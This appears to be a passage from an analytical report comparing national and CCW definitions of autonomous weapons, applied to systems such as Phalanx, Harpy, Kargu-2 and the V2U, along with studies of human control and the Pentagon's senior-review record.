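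Governments were already divided over what to do before the rolling text existed. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules then and still do, while the majority in favour has become larger and more organised. This division is connected to the agreement on a description. Governments could accept a broad description because it committed them to almost nothing, and the rules became weaker in the same week that the description became final.

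States could therefore still weaken the description once the experts begin attaching duties to it. The December 2025 draft allowed states to modify it later and to exclude "certain types of systems", and Türkiye cited the corresponding clause when it agreed to join the consensus. A government that wants to keep its missile defences or searching drones out of a binding rule could ask for them to be excluded, and under the CCW's practice it could withhold its consent until the others agreed.

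## The same weapons under each definition

The description that experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026 does not replace any government's own text. The same weapon can therefore be autonomous in Washington, partially autonomous in Paris and merely automated in an old British manual. Six systems cover most of the range in dispute:

- Phalanx in its automatic mode, when the gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it.
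- The Harpy, the Israeli drone that circles and dives on any radar matching its settings.
- The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which finds and recognises targets but reportedly attacks only after an operator agrees.
- The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as a UN panel described its use in Libya in March 2020, hunting convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator.
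- The V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that reportedly uses AI to choose its own targets, even where jamming blocks radio control.
- Targeting software that only recommends, such as Israel's Lavender, where a person authorises each attack.

The accounts of the Altius and the V2U come from Just Security, which relied on Anduril's statements for the Altius and partly on Ukrainian intelligence for the V2U. The tables below omit NATO because it attaches no rule to its definition of autonomy. Each cell gives the weapon's class and then what follows from that class.

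| System | United States, 2012 | United States, 2023 | United Kingdom, 2017 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Autonomous; no senior review if it defends a crewed ship or base | Same, and it may also defend uncrewed vessels | Automated; no special rule | Covered; human involvement must suit the context |
| Harpy | Probably autonomous; senior review | Autonomous; senior review | Automated; no special rule | Covered; outcome depends on context |
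| Altius, with operator consent | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Semi-autonomous; senior review only if it keeps an autonomous mode | Automated; no special rule | Probably covered; consent should be enough |
| Kargu-2, as reported | Autonomous; senior review | Autonomous; senior review | Automated; no special rule | Covered; outcome unclear |
| V2U, as reported | Autonomous; senior review | Autonomous; senior review | Automated; no special rule | Covered; outcome unclear |
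| Recommending software | Outside the directive | Outside the directive | Not a weapon | Not a weapon; general rules on military AI since 2024 |

| System | China, 2018 | China, 2022 | France, since 2021 | CCW description, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Not covered; no rule | Acceptable, unless merely automatic; national measures | Automated, or partially autonomous with conditions | Covered; recommended limits |
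| Harpy | Not covered; no rule | Neither class; no rule | Partially autonomous if it has a link and commanders set limits | Covered; recommended limits |
| Altius, with operator consent | Not covered; no rule | Acceptable; national measures | Partially autonomous at most; conditions on commanders | Covered if it can attack without consent |
| Kargu-2, as reported | Not covered; no rule | Neither class; no rule | Partially autonomous if it has a link and commanders set limits | Covered; recommended limits |
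| V2U, as reported | Not covered, on public evidence; no rule | Neither class; no rule | Partially autonomous if it has a link and commanders set limits | Covered; recommended limits |
| Recommending software | Not covered; no rule | Probably outside; no rule | Outside the 2021 conditions | Not covered |

None of the eight texts clearly forbids any of the six systems. Britain's 2022 policy comes closest, because the government opposes weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. That might rule out the Kargu-2 or the V2U, but somebody chose where and when to launch them, and the ministry might count that as enough involvement.

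### When the operator's consent counts

The Altius is hard to classify because Anduril has described it in two ways. The company marketed the drone with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts a person "in the loop". Just Security concludes that the forces use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

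Under the 2012 directive, whether the drone needed senior review depended on its intended use. An Altius that waited for consent was exempt as long as it would not pick new targets after losing its link. The 2023 directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. If the Pentagon bought the Altius with its supervised mode available for attacks, the drone would need senior approval even if crews rarely used that mode.

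Whether the CCW description covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do. An Altius that cannot fire until it receives a signal cannot attack by itself, so the description does not cover it. But if operator approval is required only by the manual, or by a setting the crew can change, the description covers the drone even on missions where an operator approves every shot.

Most loitering munitions, drones that circle before attacking, appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval, according to Bode (2025) in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*. Bode adds that armies with this ability may eventually use it.

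### Libya and the V2U

The UN panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out its missions from start to finish. Bode points out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". If that advertising was accurate, the drone fits the CCW description regardless of what happened in Libya.

Under the American definition, the drone was autonomous if it was searching for convoys in general. If somebody had picked out a particular convoy before launch, the drone could still have been semi-autonomous after losing contact, much like a homing missile.

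In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight, prioritize targets and detonate after losing the signal. They would be semi-autonomous under American policy, although they could do much of the attack alone.

The V2U comes nearest to meeting China's 2018 definition. If the reports are right, nobody controls it during the attack, and nobody can stop it while its radio is jammed. But the definition also requires a weapon to kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" and to learn in the field. The V2U selects its targets, and there is no public evidence that it learns in the field. Under Britain's 2017 doctrine it would have counted as automated, because an autonomous system had to understand what a commander wants, and recognising a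 target through a camera does not meet that requirement.

France's classification of the V2U depends partly on whether Russian commanders limit the time, area and targets of each mission. Investigators who recovered a V2U could study its software and test what it can do, which is the information the CCW description requires, but they could not learn from the wreck what orders its unit had received.

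### Radars, guns and software

In 2012, an official could have argued that "enemy radars of this type" was a specific target group and that the Harpy drone was therefore semi-autonomous. The 2023 glossary rules out that reading.

Human Rights Watch (2013) used Phalanx as its example of the supervised defences that the American directive exempts from senior review. Some ships' guns have targets other than missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that Russia's state arms exporter, Rosoboronexport, advertises that the AK-630M-2 naval gun can also hit "open enemy manpower" on the shore. If the US Navy let such a gun select people as targets by itself, the gun would fall outside the exemption in both versions of the directive.

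Software that recommends targets falls outside nearly every definition because a person decides. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* likewise classes Lavender separately from autonomous weapons because it needs human authorisation. The 2012 directive did not expressly exclude systems that are not weapon systems, as the later version does, but it also regulated only weapon systems, so such software still fell outside it.

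### The tanks that scattered

The commander's choice can also become outdated during a mission. Suppose scouts see ten enemy tanks in a column, and a brigade commander orders a swarm of drones to destroy that formation. The swarm arrives half an hour after the sighting, when the tanks have already scattered for cover. At 30 kilometres an hour they could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres that may also contain tanks from other units. After an hour the area would be four times as large.

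Under the 2023 directive the swarm was semi-autonomous when it took off, because a person had selected a particular formation. Whether it still is depends on what its software does when it finds no column:

- If the drones give up or ask for instructions, they remain semi-autonomous. The directive already requires this of any weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended.
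- If a scout drone has followed each tank since the sighting, the swarm is only tracking targets that a person chose, which the directive allows.
- If the drones attack any tank of the right model, they are acting as autonomous weapons, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.
- If they try to recognise the original ten, for example from heat patterns that the scouts recorded, the answer is unclear.

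The answer for that last kind of software may depend on the definition of target selection, which the Pentagon changed in 2023. The 2012 wording defined selection as determining that a target is to be engaged, so the commander had already selected all ten tanks. The 2023 wording defines it as identifying a target for engagement, so a drone that decides whether a tank is one of the ten is arguably selecting it. The change probably matters little for most weapons.

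The swarm does not qualify under the rule for homing munitions either, because no procedure could make it likely that the drones would detect only the chosen tanks across 700 square kilometres of contested ground.

A swarm built to hunt by model would need senior review before development. The Department of Defense directive also requires combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each region, to ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. So if the swarm had been classed as semi-autonomous, sending it to hunt for any tank in the area without that approval would break the directive, even though the drones had not changed.

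Under the other texts, the scattering matters in different ways:

| Text | Effect of the scattering |
|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Unclear, since "specific target group" had no definition; if the link failed, the drones could not attack tanks that nobody had selected |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | None; the swarm was automated throughout |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Officials must judge whether the human involvement still suits the context |
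| China, 2018 | None; the swarm attacks only tanks |
| China, 2022 | None; the swarm is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time |
| France, since 2021 | Commanders must approve a change of target, unless their original order covered every tank in the area |
| CCW, 2026 | None if the swarm could always hunt by type, since it was already covered; otherwise unclear |

In France, the wording of the order therefore matters a great deal. "Destroy that column" would require the swarm to request permission again, but "destroy tanks inside this circle for the next hour" would not. The second order gives a commander less reason to look closely at what is inside the circle, but it would be easier to comply with.

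Just Security, which raised the example, points out that if the swarm then broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike was responsible. It suggests that the Pentagon explain how narrowly a target group must be defined. One simple rule would be that a group remains selected only while a person or a sensor keeps its members in view. The exemption would then not cover the pursuit by heat pattern, which seems right, since a mistaken match would kill the crew of a tank that nobody had chosen.

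### Studies that compare definitions

In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that ten states, the ICRC and NATO had issued between 2012 and 2020. They found four recurring features: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use.

Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning. Four, including the British one, specified no purpose. Some treated autonomy as the absence of human control. The two researchers consider this a mistake, because a machine can act without help and still be under human control. They also noticed that Britain had adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system while keeping its own, so two different tests applied at once.

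Their main criticism was that high-threshold definitions, which cover only machines more advanced than any in service, draw attention away from existing weapons. The British column for 2017 and the Chinese column for 2018 support this criticism, because in each column the answer is the same for a gun from the 1970s and for a drone that reportedly uses AI to find its own targets.

Under the definition Taddeo and Blanchard propose, an autonomous weapon must be able to change its internal state in pursuit of a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and must "identify, select or attack" a target by itself. A landmine does not qualify because it only reacts to a trigger. The "or" makes the definition very broad. The Altius qualifies because it identifies targets alone, even though a person approves each attack. The other four weapons in the tables also qualify. Targeting software might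 qualify too if its purpose is to apply force.

They wanted a definition free of policy aims, leaving control to separate rules. The breadth is useful for that purpose, because a ministry could list every weapon that qualifies and then decide what controls each one needs. A ban based on the definition would be unworkable. The study compares only what governments wrote, and does not examine how any defence ministry classified a particular weapon.

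Koniar (2024), in *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, instead divides the definitions into those based on the relation between the person and the machine, such as the American one, and those based on how complex the machine's decisions are, such as the old British one. He argues that neither approach yields a definition fit for regulation. This seems too pessimistic about definitions based on the human role, which can be applied fairly easily to most of the six systems. They are harder to apply to the Altius and the scattered tanks, where the human role can change from one mission to the next or during a flight.

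### What air-defence crews control

Armed forces settled much of the human role in practice before governments wrote it down. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems from around the world and studied in detail the human role in four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Three had shot down airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the fourth, the American Patriot, had shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

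They found that as machines took over more tasks, crews moved from active control to passive supervision. The remaining work was small but very difficult. An operator may have nothing useful to do for hours, then only a few seconds to judge a machine whose workings are hard to follow. The French-made Crotale, a typical design, detects and tracks targets automatically and gives its operator a limited time to override its choice.

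They argue that human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and can question the machine's choice instead of trusting it. An operator with only a stop button could meet the American requirement for a supervised weapon, which is the ability to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, without meeting these conditions.

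Bode and Watts conclude that decades of using air-defence systems have created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is appropriate. They report that 89 states operate such systems, so many armed forces have contributed to the norm. Bode later extended the argument to loitering munitions and targeting software. The anti-personnel loitering munitions she examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, which puts more time and distance between a person's decision and the strike. People using targeting software still make the final decision, but they tend to trust its output too much and to prefer acting over waiting.

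The four detailed studies all examine failures, so they show how supervision breaks down but not how often. A navy may also accept a limited human role for one purpose without thinking it appropriate in general. The British ministry accepted Phalanx because nobody can react in time to a shell already in the air, and that reasoning does not apply to a drone that has six hours to search. Still, the history fits the argument, since Phalanx had been in service for more than 30 years when the Pentagon wrote an exemption that suited it.

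In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee, Watts urged the government to adopt an operative definition in line with those of partners such as the United States, and to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used.

### The record of senior reviews

The American directive has the most definite procedure of any of these texts, so its record should show what effect a definition has in practice. In March 2019, six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been "required to undergo the Senior Review" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

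There are several possible explanations. The services may have kept to the exemptions, which cover missile defences and any weapon whose targets a person selects. Some officers wrongly believed that the directive banned anything more autonomous. The most advanced projects may also still have been in research, which the directive does not cover.

After the January 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, US defense officials stopped answering questions about particular weapons. In August 2023 a senior official said of the reviews, "We have started that process," but would not say more because the subject was "not unclassified". In September a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

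That remark is the best public evidence that the senior review has ever taken place. It came seven months after a rewrite that, according to Breaking Defense (2023), turned an amorphous process into "a clear procedure you can actually do". The timing suggests that the new procedure made a difference, but we cannot tell from one remark how many weapons were reviewed or whether officials rejected any. The public also lost access to the number of weapons reviewed in 2023. Until at least 2019, it could learn that the number was zero.

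A weapon that skips senior review still faces some scrutiny. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three processes that people often confuse. Since 1974, lawyers have reviewed whether new American weapons could be used lawfully. Testers establish what a weapon can do, and the senior review checks that it satisfies the directive.

Wood and Hamilton find that time pressure affects the senior review most. Units have good reason to retrain a drone's software on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. Companies would decide whether to use the advice, so the proposal could speed up reviews but would not add a check.

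### Replicator and the drone build-up

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who had signed the new directive that January, launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to keep pace with China. According to DefenseScoop, she said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and pointed out that the military had used autonomy for decades in Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns.

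Both statements are consistent with the directive. A drone can fly and navigate by itself and still leave the choice of target to a person. But this is harder with thousands of drones, because a few operators cannot examine every target they find. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that experts told the Associated Press that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles. That November, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

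Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre, gave a much more modest account at the time. "There's no AI running around on its own," she told the agency. Replicator's announced aims do not show which of the two accounts proved right, because they don't include how many drones the forces received or how many could choose targets.

The build-up has since accelerated without any published change to the 2023 definitions. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that in the summer of 2026 Hegseth ordered that a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems be created, reporting directly to senior leadership. That autumn Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command, and the leaders of an effort called Project Agincourt have since set deadlines for firming up the plan, Vincent reports. The Pentagon's Project Whiplash is also reportedly developing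 autonomous armed jet skis, which could eventually become fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security.

### What other governments have fielded

The spread of these weapons also doesn't closely follow the dates of the definitions. Phalanx became operational in the late 1970s and the Harpy in the early 1990s, long before any government defined an autonomous weapon. Bode reports that at least 15 armed forces had loitering munitions by 2025. Most of that growth resulted from the weapons' performance in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and there is no sign that a government's choice of definition caused it.

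All five permanent members of the UN Security Council operate air-defence systems, according to Bode and Watts. Britain called Phalanx automated in 2017 and brought it under its policy on human involvement in 2022 without any known change to the gun. China can operate such defences under any of its texts. France's distinction between full and partial autonomy might have more effect on a Crotale battery, which would have to meet the conditions for partial autonomy if the ministry did not class it as automated.

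Rewording a definition can therefore change a weapon's paperwork without affecting the weapon itself. The clearest exceptions are the 2023 US changes for guns that defend uncrewed ships and for drones with an optional autonomous mode. Even in these cases, no public document shows that a particular weapon went ahead or was stopped because of the change.

Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. The Pentagon knows which weapons its senior officials have approved, and it has to report on approvals to Congress each year. Drone units know which modes they switch on. STM or its customers may hold flight data that would settle what the Kargu-2 did in Libya.

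Other evidence may not exist. The British ministry has no definition of autonomous weapons, so it may have no count of them, and outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese officials keep such records.
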